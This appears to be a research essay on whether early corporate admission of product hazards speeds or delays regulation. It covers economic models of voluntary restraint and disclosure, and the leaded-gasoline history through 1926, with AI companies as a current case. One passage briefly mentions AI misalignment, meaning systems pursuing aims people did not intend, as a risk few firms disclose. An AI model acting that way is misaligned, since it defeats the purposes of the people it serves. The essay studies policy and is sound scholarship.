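# Did Early Corporate Acknowledgment of Product Hazards Delay or Hasten Regulation?

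## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Companies are often the first to learn that their products are dangerous, because they employ the toxicologists and their own workers tend to fall ill first. Some companies have kept such findings private for decades. Others have admitted part of a hazard and denied the rest, and a few have announced the hazard and asked governments to regulate it. Historians, economists and public health researchers have studied these choices one industry at a time, mostly in cases where a company hid a hazard and people were harmed.

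People usually expect a company's silence to delay regulation. Le Menestrel and Rode, in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, point out that bans and safety standards often rest on information that companies generate themselves, so a company that withholds it can delay or distort a rule. The best-known cases seem to fit this expectation. Makers of cigarettes and leaded gasoline denied that their products endangered the public, and governments took decades to impose firm limits. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have behaved differently. ABC News reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called their own models dangerous and in need of regulation in September 2026.

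Early acknowledgment of a hazard should hasten regulation if silence delays it, but an industry that speaks first can also offer a voluntary code in place of a statute, or ask for a statute that suits it. It is harder than it looks to test whether early acknowledgment changes the timing of regulation, and in which direction, partly because "acknowledgment" and "regulation" each cover several different things.

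### Knowing, telling, admitting and asking

Internal knowledge means evidence of a hazard that a company holds and has neither published nor reported to a regulator. A company can report a hazard to a regulator without telling the public. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to the public. An agency that receives such a report can use the powers it already has, but the voters and legislators who would have to press for new powers may not learn of the hazard.

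Public acknowledgment is a company's open statement that its product causes, or may cause, a specified harm. The harm has to be specified because a company may admit one danger and not mention another. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded. Saeri and colleagues treat disclosure as an imperfect proxy for what a company recognizes, because a company may see a risk and keep quiet for competitive reasons, or mention one as a gesture and do nothing about it.

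Partial acknowledgment means admitting one hazard while denying a wider one. A manufacturer may admit that a chemical poisons its workers but insist that customers are safe, or admit deaths but blame people who misuse the product.

Statements to investors may not count as acknowledging a hazard. The share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to *Whose Risks Count?*. But "material" here means important to investors, and an earlier analysis that Saeri and colleagues cite found that US filings mainly discuss legal and competitive concerns. A company can list many such risks without naming a harm to anyone but its shareholders.

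Finally, a company can admit a hazard and ask for rules at the same time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of the largest models and a government power to block the release of unsafe ones. Some observers discount such requests. Experts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press for the ABC News story thought the companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. A request for regulation is compatible with regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the regulated companies, often by burdening smaller rivals.

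### What counts as regulation

A voluntary standard is a limit or practice that companies adopt without legal compulsion, such as the halt in leaded gasoline sales in 1925. It can protect people immediately, but it can also lead legislators to conclude that no law is needed. Companies forestall regulation when their actions make a binding rule less likely, later or weaker. Economists call this preemption, a word that has a different meaning in American law.

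A binding rule is a legal requirement with a penalty for breach. The lightest kind is a duty to warn or report, which leaves the product on sale but can still change conduct. Saeri and colleagues cite a study in which British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once the law made them report those emissions. A limit, a licensing requirement or a ban goes further and alters the product or removes it from sale. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, in the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards*, count labeling requirements, restrictions and bans as regulatory measures. They exclude a decision to study a risk further or to put a substance on a list of chemicals of concern. That seems the right place to draw the line, though it leaves out much of what governments do in the first years after a warning.

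Some laws shield companies by limiting lawsuits or through US federal preemption, in which federal law bars states from making their own rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how weaker federal regulation preempted state efforts against tobacco. A tally that counted every statute as a gain for public safety would misclassify such a law.

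The answer can depend on which outcome is measured. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to disclose their safety procedures or report incidents, and by Amodei's account helped to pass them. The power to block a release was still a proposal when he wrote. Law followed the AI companies' warnings within a few years if the outcome is reporting duties, but has not yet done so if the outcome is limits on American AI models.

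### Regulatory lag

Regulatory lag is the number of years between a stated starting event and the first binding rule. The result depends on which starting event is chosen. In an invented example, the makers of solvent A learned in 1950 that it damages the liver, denied this until 1978 and faced an exposure limit in 1980. The makers of solvent B learned of a similar hazard in 1960, announced it in 1962 and faced a limit in 1982. The lag is 30 years for A and 22 for B if it starts when the makers learned of the hazard, but 2 years for A and 20 for B if it starts when they acknowledged it.

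| | Solvent A (hidden) | Solvent B (announced early) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal knowledge | 1950 | 1960 |
| Public acknowledgment | 1978 | 1962 |
| First binding rule | 1980 | 1982 |
| Lag from internal knowledge | 30 years | 22 years |
| Lag from public acknowledgment | 2 years | 20 years |

If the lag is measured from internal knowledge, candor appears to have brought the rule eight years sooner, but if it is measured from public acknowledgment, candor appears to have delayed the rule by eighteen years. The lag also depends on which government action counts as regulation. If the government had required a warning label on solvent B in 1968, and the label counted, the solvent's lag would be fourteen years shorter by either measure, even if nobody's exposure changed.

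The time to regulation is better measured from when a company learned of a hazard, because that is when it could first choose whether to disclose it. Measuring from public acknowledgment introduces a bias, since a company that waits until a law is nearly written will always show a short lag.

It is hard to establish when a company first knew about a hazard. Even the dates of public warnings can be disputed. The preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898 and a similar signal about CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer, to 1974, but it acknowledges that some may see earlier clues about CFCs. Inside a company there are more possible dates. A worried letter from a plant doctor, an animal study and a paper for the board may be ten years apart, and a historian who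 wants to show a long lag can count from the letter.

### Why the record misleads

Companies often admit a hazard when rules are already on the way. The best measurements are of a related behavior, companies' reporting of their own legal violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy reduces penalties for companies that report their own breaches of environmental law. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. *Turning Themselves In* found that self-reporting was also more likely after inspections and among facilities the agency had singled out for scrutiny, but it too analyzes the Audit Policy, so it adds little independent confirmation.

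Confessing to a violation differs from admitting that a product is dangerous. Reid and Toffel's (2008) study of climate disclosure, *Responding to Public and Private Politics*, comes closer to the second. It found that threats of state regulation aimed at a firm's own industry made the firm more likely to adopt practices in line with the climate movement's aims, including public disclosure. Regulation aimed at other industries had the same effect. A researcher studying the timing of admissions therefore can't show that a company spoke without regulatory pressure just by checking that no rule was pending against its own industry, since the company may have been responding to regulation of another.

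Internal documents that show what a company knew are available mostly where there were lawsuits. *Unveiling chemical industry secrets* (Dong and Gagnon, 2025) found 18 peer-reviewed studies built on chemical companies' internal documents, and 15 of them used documents that first came out through litigation. Seven of the 18 concerned one weedkiller ingredient, Monsanto's glyphosate. *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents* (Gagnon and Dong, 2023) found 37 such studies of the drug industry. Almost all of them drew most of their documents from legal proceedings, and the 37 together covered only a handful of products.

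Even within one industry, the documents available to researchers depend on which companies were sued. *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China*, a study of British American Tobacco's lobbying on secondhand smoke, had little access to papers from the company's Chinese subsidiary, which the plaintiffs had not named in their suits. *Transnational Tobacco Company Interests in Smokeless Tobacco in Europe* had the same problem with Imperial Tobacco, Japan Tobacco International and Swedish Match. It found no documents showing sustained industry opposition to Europe's 1992 ban on snus, an oral tobacco, either because the companies had stayed quiet or because the archive was incomplete. The paper considered the second explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

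The gap affects the two solvents differently. Lawsuits would probably have revealed the 1950 date for A. The makers of B announced the hazard within two years, so a court might never have ordered them to open their files, and the 1960 date would then be missing. In practice, the better measure of lag is available mainly for companies that hid a hazard.

Hazards that companies admitted and quickly fixed leave little trace, because they give people little to complain about. The case studies in the European Environment Agency's first volume were all "false negatives", meaning that warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 alleged examples of needless regulation and accepted four: the 1976 swine flu campaign in the United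 States, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. Those cases could be found because critics of regulation had complained about them.

One recorded case involves Manville, the asbestos company that filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Le Menestrel and Rode recount that in 1986, soon after learning that its fiberglass might raise cancer rates, Manville labeled the product as possibly carcinogenic despite its lawyers' reluctance. Nearly five years passed before it became clear that the excess of cancers among fiberglass workers was too small to justify the label. Their chapter covers the episode in one paragraph, while asbestos had a whole chapter in the first volume. Such collections include very few candid companies and give readers little idea how quickly regulators responded to them.

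The question is hard to test because no one can observe what would have happened had the company acted otherwise. Comparing a candid industry with a secretive one does not solve this problem, because the two usually differ in other ways. For example, a company with a safe substitute ready to sell loses little by admitting a hazard, and a government loses little by banning a product that can be replaced. Early admission and early regulation would then occur together even if neither caused the other. Bommasani and colleagues try to limit the problem by concentrating on "critical junctures", moments when regulation could have changed the result. This constrains the guesswork, although historians choose the junctures knowing how events turned out.

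### What each kind of evidence can show

Economists use models to work out what a company gains from speaking or staying silent under stated assumptions, such as how likely a law is and how much the hazard would cost to fix. These models can show that a voluntary step forestalls a law under some conditions and invites one under others. Researchers need evidence to tell how often each set of conditions holds and whether the assumptions are true. A model might assume that customers reward honesty, for example, but research cited by Le Menestrel and Rode found that they did so only under very limited conditions.

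Case histories built on company documents are the best source for who knew what, and when. They sometimes also show motive, which no statistical study can do. But *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, based on a close reading of more than 1,784 British American Tobacco documents, cautions that emails and strategy papers may bear several readings, reflect personal ambition or office politics, and fail to represent all senior managers. It still rates them above interviews, in which executives can give self-serving answers. Cases are easier to compare when they cover the same questions. The Late Lessons studies each cover when the first plausible warning came, where the knowledge originated and what societies did with it, according to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013). This consistency does not correct for any bias in how the editors chose the cases.

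Researchers can use statistics to compare many firms that disclosed problems with firms that did not. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that reported their own violations, and that firms that also committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance. This is direct evidence that self-reporting changes how regulators behave, and the lighter treatment seems to have been deserved here. However, the study concerns the enforcement of existing rules, and new rules are much rarer. An industry may get its first binding limit once in a century, which leaves researchers with few observations and many possible explanations.

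Survey experiments avoid reverse causation by randomly assigning participants to read different texts, such as a statement that an industry has admitted a hazard or promised to limit it. Researchers then ask whether the government should regulate, and any difference in the answers must come from the text. However, these experiments measure opinions given within minutes, and public opinion can shift long before a legislature acts, or without a legislature acting at all.

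AI is the one case that researchers can follow as it happens. They can date each company's statements as they appear, without needing a lawsuit and without hindsight biasing the account. Bommasani and colleagues draw lessons from oil and tobacco but say they do not mean to suggest that AI companies share those industries' motives or will follow the same path. They note that many AI companies have published safety frameworks with thresholds that are supposed to trigger action, and that it remains to be seen whether real accountability will match those declarations. The companies' internal papers are mostly closed, so nobody outside can yet say how long Anthropic or OpenAI knew of a given hazard before mentioning it. For AI, the lag from internal knowledge to regulation therefore has no firm starting date, and the United States has not yet set a federal limit that would end it.

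## What economic theory predicts

Economists have studied companies' voluntary restraint more closely than their admissions of hazards. The two often occur together, since a company that limits its own product has to give some reason for it. But restraint weakens the public's reason to campaign for a law, because it already provides part of what the law would, while an admission strengthens it, because people learn that they have more to lose.

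### The forestalling model

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) explains how an industry can make it not worthwhile for its customers to campaign for a law. In its example, customers dislike an industry's pollution and could campaign for a legal limit, but campaigning is expensive because they have to find out how the pollution affects them, agree on a demand and pay for lobbying. Firms organize more easily because there are few of them and each can work out what a law would cost it.

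The firms move first and choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, possibly none. Citizens see the cut and decide whether to campaign. If they do, both sides spend money on influence, and the government's limit depends on how much each side spent. The firms know this in advance, so they choose the cut that leaves them the most profit once citizens have responded.

Suppose a law is worth 100 to citizens after they have paid for lobbying, and organizing costs them 30. A campaign would leave them 70 better off. If the firms volunteer a cut that citizens value at 70, citizens gain nothing more by campaigning, so they don't campaign, and a law they would have won never passes.

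In the full model, restraint worth 70 is slightly too little to prevent a campaign, because citizens keep the voluntary cut and can campaign for more on top of it. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under a condition on how lobbying works, a voluntary cut makes the total cut after a campaign larger and the citizens' lobbying costs smaller. Suppose every 8 units of voluntary restraint add 1 unit to the value of a campaign. Restraint worth 80 then raises that value from 100 to 110, which leaves 80 after the organizing cost of 30, so citizens again have no reason to campaign.

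The industry will offer voluntary restraint only if it costs less than the law would. Suppose each unit of value that restraint provides to citizens costs the industry 1, and a law would cost it 110, including its own lobbying. The industry will then offer citizens fewer than 110 units of value.

| Cost of organizing | Restraint needed to prevent a campaign | What happens | Citizens gain | Industry pays |
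|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | No restraint, no law | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 40 | Restraint, no law | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 80 | Restraint, no law | 80 | 80 |
| 9 | 104 | Restraint, no law | 104 | 104 |
| 2 | 112 | No restraint, a law | 98 | 110 |

As organizing gets cheaper for consumers, firms restrain themselves more, until forestalling a law costs them more than the law would. At that point they stop restraining themselves and fight the law, and both they and consumers end up worse off than when organizing cost 9. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that governments should be careful about funding consumer advocates. But if lobbying is expensive enough, forestalling a law can be worthwhile for firms even when organizing is free.

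To forestall regulation in this model, firms must also commit to restraint they cannot undo. They might build it into a plant's design, sign a legal agreement, or tie their brand to it so publicly that they can't go back. A pledge that a company can drop next year should not change the citizens' decision, unless the citizens mistake it for a binding one.

Firms also have to cooperate, because each bears the cost of its own restraint while all of them benefit from avoiding a law. Firms that act separately can forestall a law in fewer circumstances than firms that coordinate. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, found a similar problem in a model of two firms that compete for investors' money and face a possible disclosure rule. The firms mostly disclose just enough to deter the rule, but in many cases this works only if one discloses more than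 the other, and each would prefer that the other do so. Suijs and Wielhouwer cite hedge funds as an industry that failed to avert regulation in this way.

### What an admission changes

The cost of organizing includes the cost of learning about the hazard. Maxwell and colleagues note that this cost is often very high, because the science is incomplete and hard for non-experts to use. A manufacturer that admits the hazard provides that knowledge for free. In the table, an admission that cuts the cost of organizing from 65 to 30 doubles the restraint the industry must offer, and one that cuts it from 9 to 2 leads to a law.

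An admission also makes people value a law more, but they value voluntary restraint more too, which limits the added pressure for a law. If people come to believe that the hazard is twice as bad, the law and the voluntary cut both count double while the cost of organizing stays the same, which has the same effect as halving that cost from 30 to 15. The industry then has to cut by about 97 on the original scale, instead of 80, to forestall the law. That is still cheaper than the law, so the industry can admit the hazard and forestall the law by cutting more. With these numbers, and holding the terms of the law fixed, the perceived harm has to grow more than eightfold before forestalling the law costs the industry more than the law itself.

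An admission matters more when nobody would otherwise campaign for a law. If organizing costs 120 and the law seems worth 100, a silent industry faces no campaign and has no need to restrain itself. If an admission doubles the perceived harm, the law seems worth 200 and a campaign yields a net gain of 80, so the industry must restrain itself or face a law. A company that faces no campaign therefore has a strong reason to keep quiet.

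### Whether citizens gain

In the example, citizens got 80 when the industry restrained itself, compared with 70 from campaigning against an industry that had done nothing. Maxwell and colleagues prove that when firms forestall a law, both sides do better than they would have under a law imposed without any voluntary restraint. Firms forestall a law only when doing so benefits them. Citizens accept restraint only if it leaves them at least as well off as campaigning would, and the restraint itself raises their payoff from campaigning.

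The proof requires that neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Otherwise restraint could weaken the citizens' threat to campaign, and they might settle for less than they could have won. The proof also assumes that citizens know what the law is worth to them, which matters more when companies have secrets. Suppose the law is worth 100 to citizens, but they believe it is worth 40 because the company has admitted only part of the harm. If organizing costs 30, a cut worth about 29 is enough to keep them from campaigning, when a campaign would have left them 70 better off. Partial acknowledgment combined with a small voluntary step is therefore a cheap way to forestall a law, and the welfare result does not cover this case.

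Even with full information, the alternative to voluntary restraint is a political process that already favors firms. Maxwell and colleagues show that a political campaign produces less pollution control than would be best for society, partly because each citizen leaves the work to others. Voluntary restraint can leave pollution control even further from the best level.

### When a regulator can already act

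In that model, citizens have to campaign for every rule. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) instead considers a regulator that can impose a rule at any time. The regulator prefers that the firm regulate itself, because a public rule costs money to administer. The firm would rather do nothing, but it also prefers self-regulation to a public rule and its paperwork.

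If the regulator were certain to act, the firm would restrain itself first. If the firm were certain to restrain itself, the regulator would wait, and the firm would then have no reason to bother. Neither can be predictable, so in equilibrium each acts at random, at a steady rate. The expected wait before either kind of regulation is

(1/r) ÷ (c/k + s/q − 1)

where r is the yearly discount rate, c is what restraint costs the firm, k is the extra cost to the firm of a public rule, s is the benefit of restraint as the regulator sees it, and q is the extra cost of administering a rule. With a discount rate of 5%, c twice as large as k and s three times as large as q, the expected wait is five years, and a public rule is as likely as self-regulation. If the firm had no credible way to restrain itself, the regulator would act at once.

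The regulator gains nothing from those five years, because the losses from delay exactly offset the administrative savings it expected. If administration becomes more expensive, so that s is only twice q, the wait grows to nearly seven years and the chance that it ends in a public rule rises to two thirds. Higher administrative costs make the regulator willing to wait longer, and the firm takes advantage of this.

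Egorov and Harstad predict that a boycott makes a firm more likely to restrain itself if there is no regulator. If there is a regulator, the boycott does not make the firm restrain itself any sooner, but it makes a public rule more likely. They contrast Shell with Nestlé. Shell gave up its plan to sink an oil storage facility in 1995 after two months of protest and lost sales. Years of boycotts over infant formula did not lead Nestlé to take any credible voluntary action, and governments stepped in instead.

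No one in this model has private information, so an admission has no direct role in it. The model does suggest that a voluntary offer will delay a rule when an agency already has the power to act but chooses to wait. Where no agency has that power, companies' ability to self-regulate leaves activists better off, because they would otherwise get nothing.

### Whether companies look for hazards

A company can acknowledge only the hazards it knows about, and it decides how much to investigate. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) models a firm that can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and hides bad news. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because it may not have checked. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm must publish whatever it finds.

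A hypothetical example shows the effect on research. A firm earns 100 if customers know its product is safe and 40 if they know it is dangerous, and the two are equally likely. If the law requires disclosure and the firm has not tested, customers assume an average product and the firm earns 65. Testing gives it an average of 70, so a test is worth 5. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent firm earns 60, because customers suspect it is hiding something. A firm that tests earns 100 if the product is safe and 60 if it is dangerous, because it keeps the bad result to itself. That averages 80, so the test is worth 20. A firm whose test costs 10 will therefore run it only if disclosure is voluntary.

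Liability for hiding a known danger works like a disclosure duty. It punishes a company that tested its product and hid the results, but not one that never tested. Mandatory disclosure therefore gives customers all the information companies have, but leads companies to test less, so society can be better off with or without it.

Polinsky and Shavell find the same trade-off when firms pay for harm only if they were careless, because firms in their model take proper care and so never have to pay. The trade-off disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Customers then expect full compensation, so the firm loses no sales by admitting a danger. It still wants to know about the danger to set its price. If customers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with food, the firm gains by disclosing the danger. Full compensation is a strong assumption,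 particularly for diseases that appear decades after exposure.

The model also covers only harm to customers. When a product mainly harms bystanders, bad news may cost the company few sales, and its main reason for silence is fear of a law or a lawsuit. The company should still have an incentive to avoid researching the hazard, which makes regulatory lag harder to measure. Lag is counted from when the company knew of the hazard internally, so a company that avoided the research will look as if it had a short lag.

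Marinovic and Varas (2016) found in *No news is good news* that the risk of being sued for withholding bad news crowds out favorable disclosures to investors, although stricter law may still improve the flow of information overall.

### How an admission can hasten a rule

People have reason to believe a company that speaks against its own interest. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò 2008) models a related question, whether a government can believe what a firm says about the cost of complying with a rule. If the firm says the cost is low, and would profit from the rule only if that were true, the government can believe it. If the firm would profit either way, its word is not enough, and it has to do something expensive to be believed, such as adopting the cleaner technology early. The same reasoning applies to hazards. A manufacturer with no substitute to sell is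 credible when it says its own product is hazardous, whereas one with a patented replacement has a motive to exaggerate.

An admission can also split an industry. Denicolò cites a study of California's 1992 gasoline rules, which the regional oil industry association strongly opposed but the largest firm, Arco, supported. Activists can create such splits deliberately. In a model by Lyon and Salant that Egorov and Harstad summarize, activists force individual firms to clean up, and those firms then support regulation so that their competitors bear the same cost. When some firms support a rule, legislators can no longer assume that it is unworkable.

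Finally, an admission can trigger legal duties, but only where legislators have already created them. Polinsky and Shavell note that a company testing a new drug must report to the US Food and Drug Administration any animal finding that suggests a significant risk to people. A company that has announced such a finding can hardly leave it out of its report, or later claim in court that it didn't know.

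### How it can delay or distort one

A company that moves early can shape a rule as well as prevent it. *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models two competing firms, where the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator sets a minimum standard. The regulator responds with a weaker standard, and society is worse off. Two of the three also wrote the forestalling paper, in which self-regulation leaves both sides better off. The effect on welfare therefore depends heavily on how the model describes government. In the forestalling paper the government responds to pressure, while in this one the regulator tries to do what is best for society.

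A company may want a strict rule if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. In one of Denicolò's examples, two firms sell the same good, using a dirty technology that costs nothing per unit. Profits are scaled so that each firm starts at 100. A rule then forces both to switch to a clean technology, which adds 0.125 to the leader's unit cost and 0.375 to its rival's, on a scale where the most any buyer would pay is 1. The leader's profit rises to 127 and the rival's falls to 14. The leader gains because its cost advantage over the rival, 0.25, is larger than its own added cost. A rule can also keep a new competitor out of the market. The forestalling model leaves out this motive because all its firms are identical.

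In some of Denicolò's equilibria, a firm with high compliance costs imitates one with low costs, and the government sometimes mistakenly adopts a rule that society would be better off without. Puller describes an opposite incentive, for a firm to hold back a cleaner technology so that the regulator sets a looser standard.

The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated the politics of such rules in 1983 with laws against Sunday liquor sales. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because they sold more when legal shops were closed. The moral campaigners give legislators a respectable reason to vote for a rule, and the interested firms may supply money or influence its details. A company that admits a hazard can be both campaigner and interested firm, and critics accuse AI companies of roughly this. Such an alliance should bring a law sooner, but the law might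 mostly burden the company's competitors.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

The date of a rule cannot settle which account is right. As Denicolò notes, a rule that follows voluntary action may mean that the action triggered it, that an attempt to forestall it failed, or that it would otherwise have been stricter. Who lobbied for the rule, and what it contained, say more:

- Companies that are forestalling a law should act after a threat appears, do about as much as it takes to quiet their critics, and lobby against the statute. They should do little where critics have no hope of organizing.
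- If an offer of self-regulation is buying time from a regulator, the delay should appear where an agency already has the power to act, and last longer where a rule would be expensive to administer.
- An admission that hastens a law by informing people should turn up in the arguments of campaigners and legislators. The law should also bind competitors that admitted nothing, and admissions that were costly to the speaker should have more effect than convenient ones.
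- A company that is raising its rivals' costs should be able to comply more cheaply than they can. It should ask for the law openly while its trade association resists, and gain market share afterwards.
- Where a company has shaped the agenda, the rule may arrive on time but ask for little more than that company already does.
- If disclosure duties discourage research, companies that face them without strict liability for the harm should run fewer safety studies, and outsiders should discover more of the hazards first.

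## Leaded gasoline: a voluntary halt in 1925 and a ban in 1996

The makers of leaded gasoline stopped selling it in May 1925, when no federal agency had the power to make them. They resumed a year later, and the first federal limit based on health came in December 1973. The halt probably forestalled something, as the 48-year gap before that limit suggests, but it is doubtful that this was a federal ban.

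### Warnings before the first sale

In December 1921 a General Motors team under the engineer Thomas Midgley found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped "knock", the badly timed combustion that wastes power and can damage an engine. Physicians already knew that lead was a common industrial poison. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, names four scientists who privately warned Midgley and his superior, Charles Kettering. One of them, the chemist Charles Kraus, had worked on the compound for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who studied war gases and car exhaust, later said that the company had asked him to investigate in March 1922. He agreed on condition that he could work freely, and the company dropped the matter.

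The US Public Health Service received its own warning in October 1922 from the chemist William Mansfield Clark, who wrote that early production had already caused several serious lead poisonings and that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* describes the response recorded in the agency's files. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. The head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year, that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, and that the agency should rely on industry for data. In December Surgeon General Hugh Cumming asked DuPont, which was to manufacture the additive, whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration" but that "no actual experimental data has been taken". He still expected the average street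 to have too little lead to detect.

The companies therefore knew of the danger to workers by the end of 1922, before sales began on 1 February 1923. They had credible warnings about the danger to the public but no measurements, because they had not investigated it.

General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. Rosner and Markowitz found that the first contract, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By August 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had set up to sell the additive, had obtained the right to approve anything the Bureau published. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters, in case a newspaper got hold of one.

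### The refinery deaths

Undiluted tetraethyl lead enters the body through the skin and lungs and attacks the nervous system. Workers at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, called it the House of the Butterflies because poisoned men, some of whom died in straitjackets, snatched at insects that weren't there.

Accounts of the death toll differ. Fifteen seems the safest total, though it may be slightly low. *Tetraethyl Lead Fatal to Makers* (Bent, 1925), a newspaper investigation, provides the firmest evidence for Deepwater. It named eight men who died between September 1923 and March 1925, with dates and doctors, and DuPont confirmed the list. Five more men died at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in the last days of October 1924, and Midgley admitted to two deaths at General Motors' operation in Dayton, Ohio. Henderson gave a range of 11 to 15 in May 1925. Kovarik's article opens with a count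 of at least 19, including seven at Bayway, but later describes only five deaths there. Bent also looked into the death of a plumber who had worked at Deepwater. His death certificate listed typhoid as the cause, but his cousin recalled the doctor saying that lead poisoning hadn't helped.

The Bayway deaths came within five days and close to New York's newspapers, so the companies had to respond. On 30 October Irénée du Pont, DuPont's president, said publicly that tetraethyl lead was poisonous and that some workers had died in the experimental period. He added that people should not confuse it with the gasoline on sale, which contained less than a tenth of 1 percent of the compound. He also said that recent months had brought "only slight difficulties", but Bent pointed out that three men had died in those months. Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of reporters and blamed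 the victims for ignoring instructions.

The companies acknowledged only part of the hazard. They admitted a danger to the workers who made the additive, and often blamed them for it, but denied any danger to people who breathed the exhaust. The distinction between pure and diluted tetraethyl lead was real. Kovarik notes in *The Ethyl conflict & the media* that Henderson's first alarm rested partly on the mistaken belief that the public would be exposed to the compound at full strength. But the distinction did not answer Clark's 1922 question about lead dust.

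State and local officials acted at once. New York City's board of health banned the fuel and made it a misdemeanor to use it in a motor, according to a 1924 news story reposted as *Gasoline Additive Kills Standard Oil Scientists, Nov. 5, 1924* (2024). Rosner and Markowitz write that New York State, Philadelphia and many other places also banned sales. New York State's health commissioner later explained, however, that he had forbidden only the concentrated fluid and had allowed sales of the diluted fuel to continue under restrictions. In some other places sellers stopped voluntarily, according to TIME's *Tetraethyl Lead*. New Jersey's labor commissioner closed the Bayway plant, and in 1925 he shut Deepwater for five weeks while DuPont spent $60,000 on ventilation and other changes.

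### The halt and the conference

The Bureau of Mines released its findings on 31 October 1924, during the scandal, and judged the danger from lead in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead poisoning, objected that the Bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let dust build up. Others objected to who had paid for the study. In late April 1925, Cumming announced a conference on the question.

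Ethyl stopped sales a few days later, on 5 May, after selling about 300 million gallons. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926), the report of the expert committee that later studied the fuel, gives that date. Rosner and Markowitz put the announcement at the end of the conference, on 20 May, but the earlier date must be right, because a speaker at the conference urged the company to continue the halt it had already begun. The company had not changed its mind about the hazard. That same week Midgley told a reporter from The World, a New York newspaper, that immense sales had produced no bad effects.

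In his opening remarks, recorded in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Cumming told the delegates that no federal law gave his agency jurisdiction over shipments of tetraethyl lead, even if it proved harmful. He said restrictions were up to states and cities, but he was certain, from assurances he had received, "that no police measures will be necessary". Henderson thought the gap in the law mattered more than the fuel itself. He said federal officials would already have full authority over gasoline if it were a food, and he asked the conference to urge Congress to give some branch of government the power at least to investigate and advise.

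The rest of the day was largely an argument about whether the additive had to be proven safe or proven dangerous. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called it an "apparent gift of God" that would make petroleum go much further, and said that only proven facts could justify giving it up. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who worked for the company, promised that distribution would stop "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual danger to the public. David Edsall of Harvard answered that the evidence already showed a hazard and that only its size was unknown. His colleague Joseph Aub calculated that 50,000 tons of lead a year would spread over the country if all gasoline contained the additive, and he wanted proof of safety before sales resumed. Henderson estimated that a person on a crowded street would inhale about half a milligram of lead a day, half the daily dose that one authority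 thought would almost certainly cause poisoning over time.

Kehoe's promise put the burden of proof on the critics, though it sounds generous. The resolution put to the conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee to report by January, with sales suspended until then. It did not mention new powers.

### The 1926 report

The committee had seven members, all scientists or physicians from outside the industry, and it had about seven months to do its work. The Public Health Service examined 252 men in Ohio, in five groups. Two groups were drivers and two were garage or filling station workers, and in each pair one group used leaded gasoline and the other did not. The fifth group worked in factories with heavy exposure to lead dust. The doctors looked for symptoms of lead poisoning, lead in feces and "stippling", dark specks in red blood cells that lead can cause. A draft of the results survives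 in one committee member's papers, and Kovarik reproduces it in an earlier paper, also called *ETHYL* (2003).

| Group | Men | With stippling | With high fecal lead | With symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, unleaded | 36 | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| Drivers, leaded | 77 | 12% | 2% | 0% |
| Garage workers, unleaded | 21 | 24% | 6% | 0% |
| Garage workers, leaded | 57 | 46% | 14% | 0% |
| Lead industry workers | 61 | 93% | 81% | 23% |

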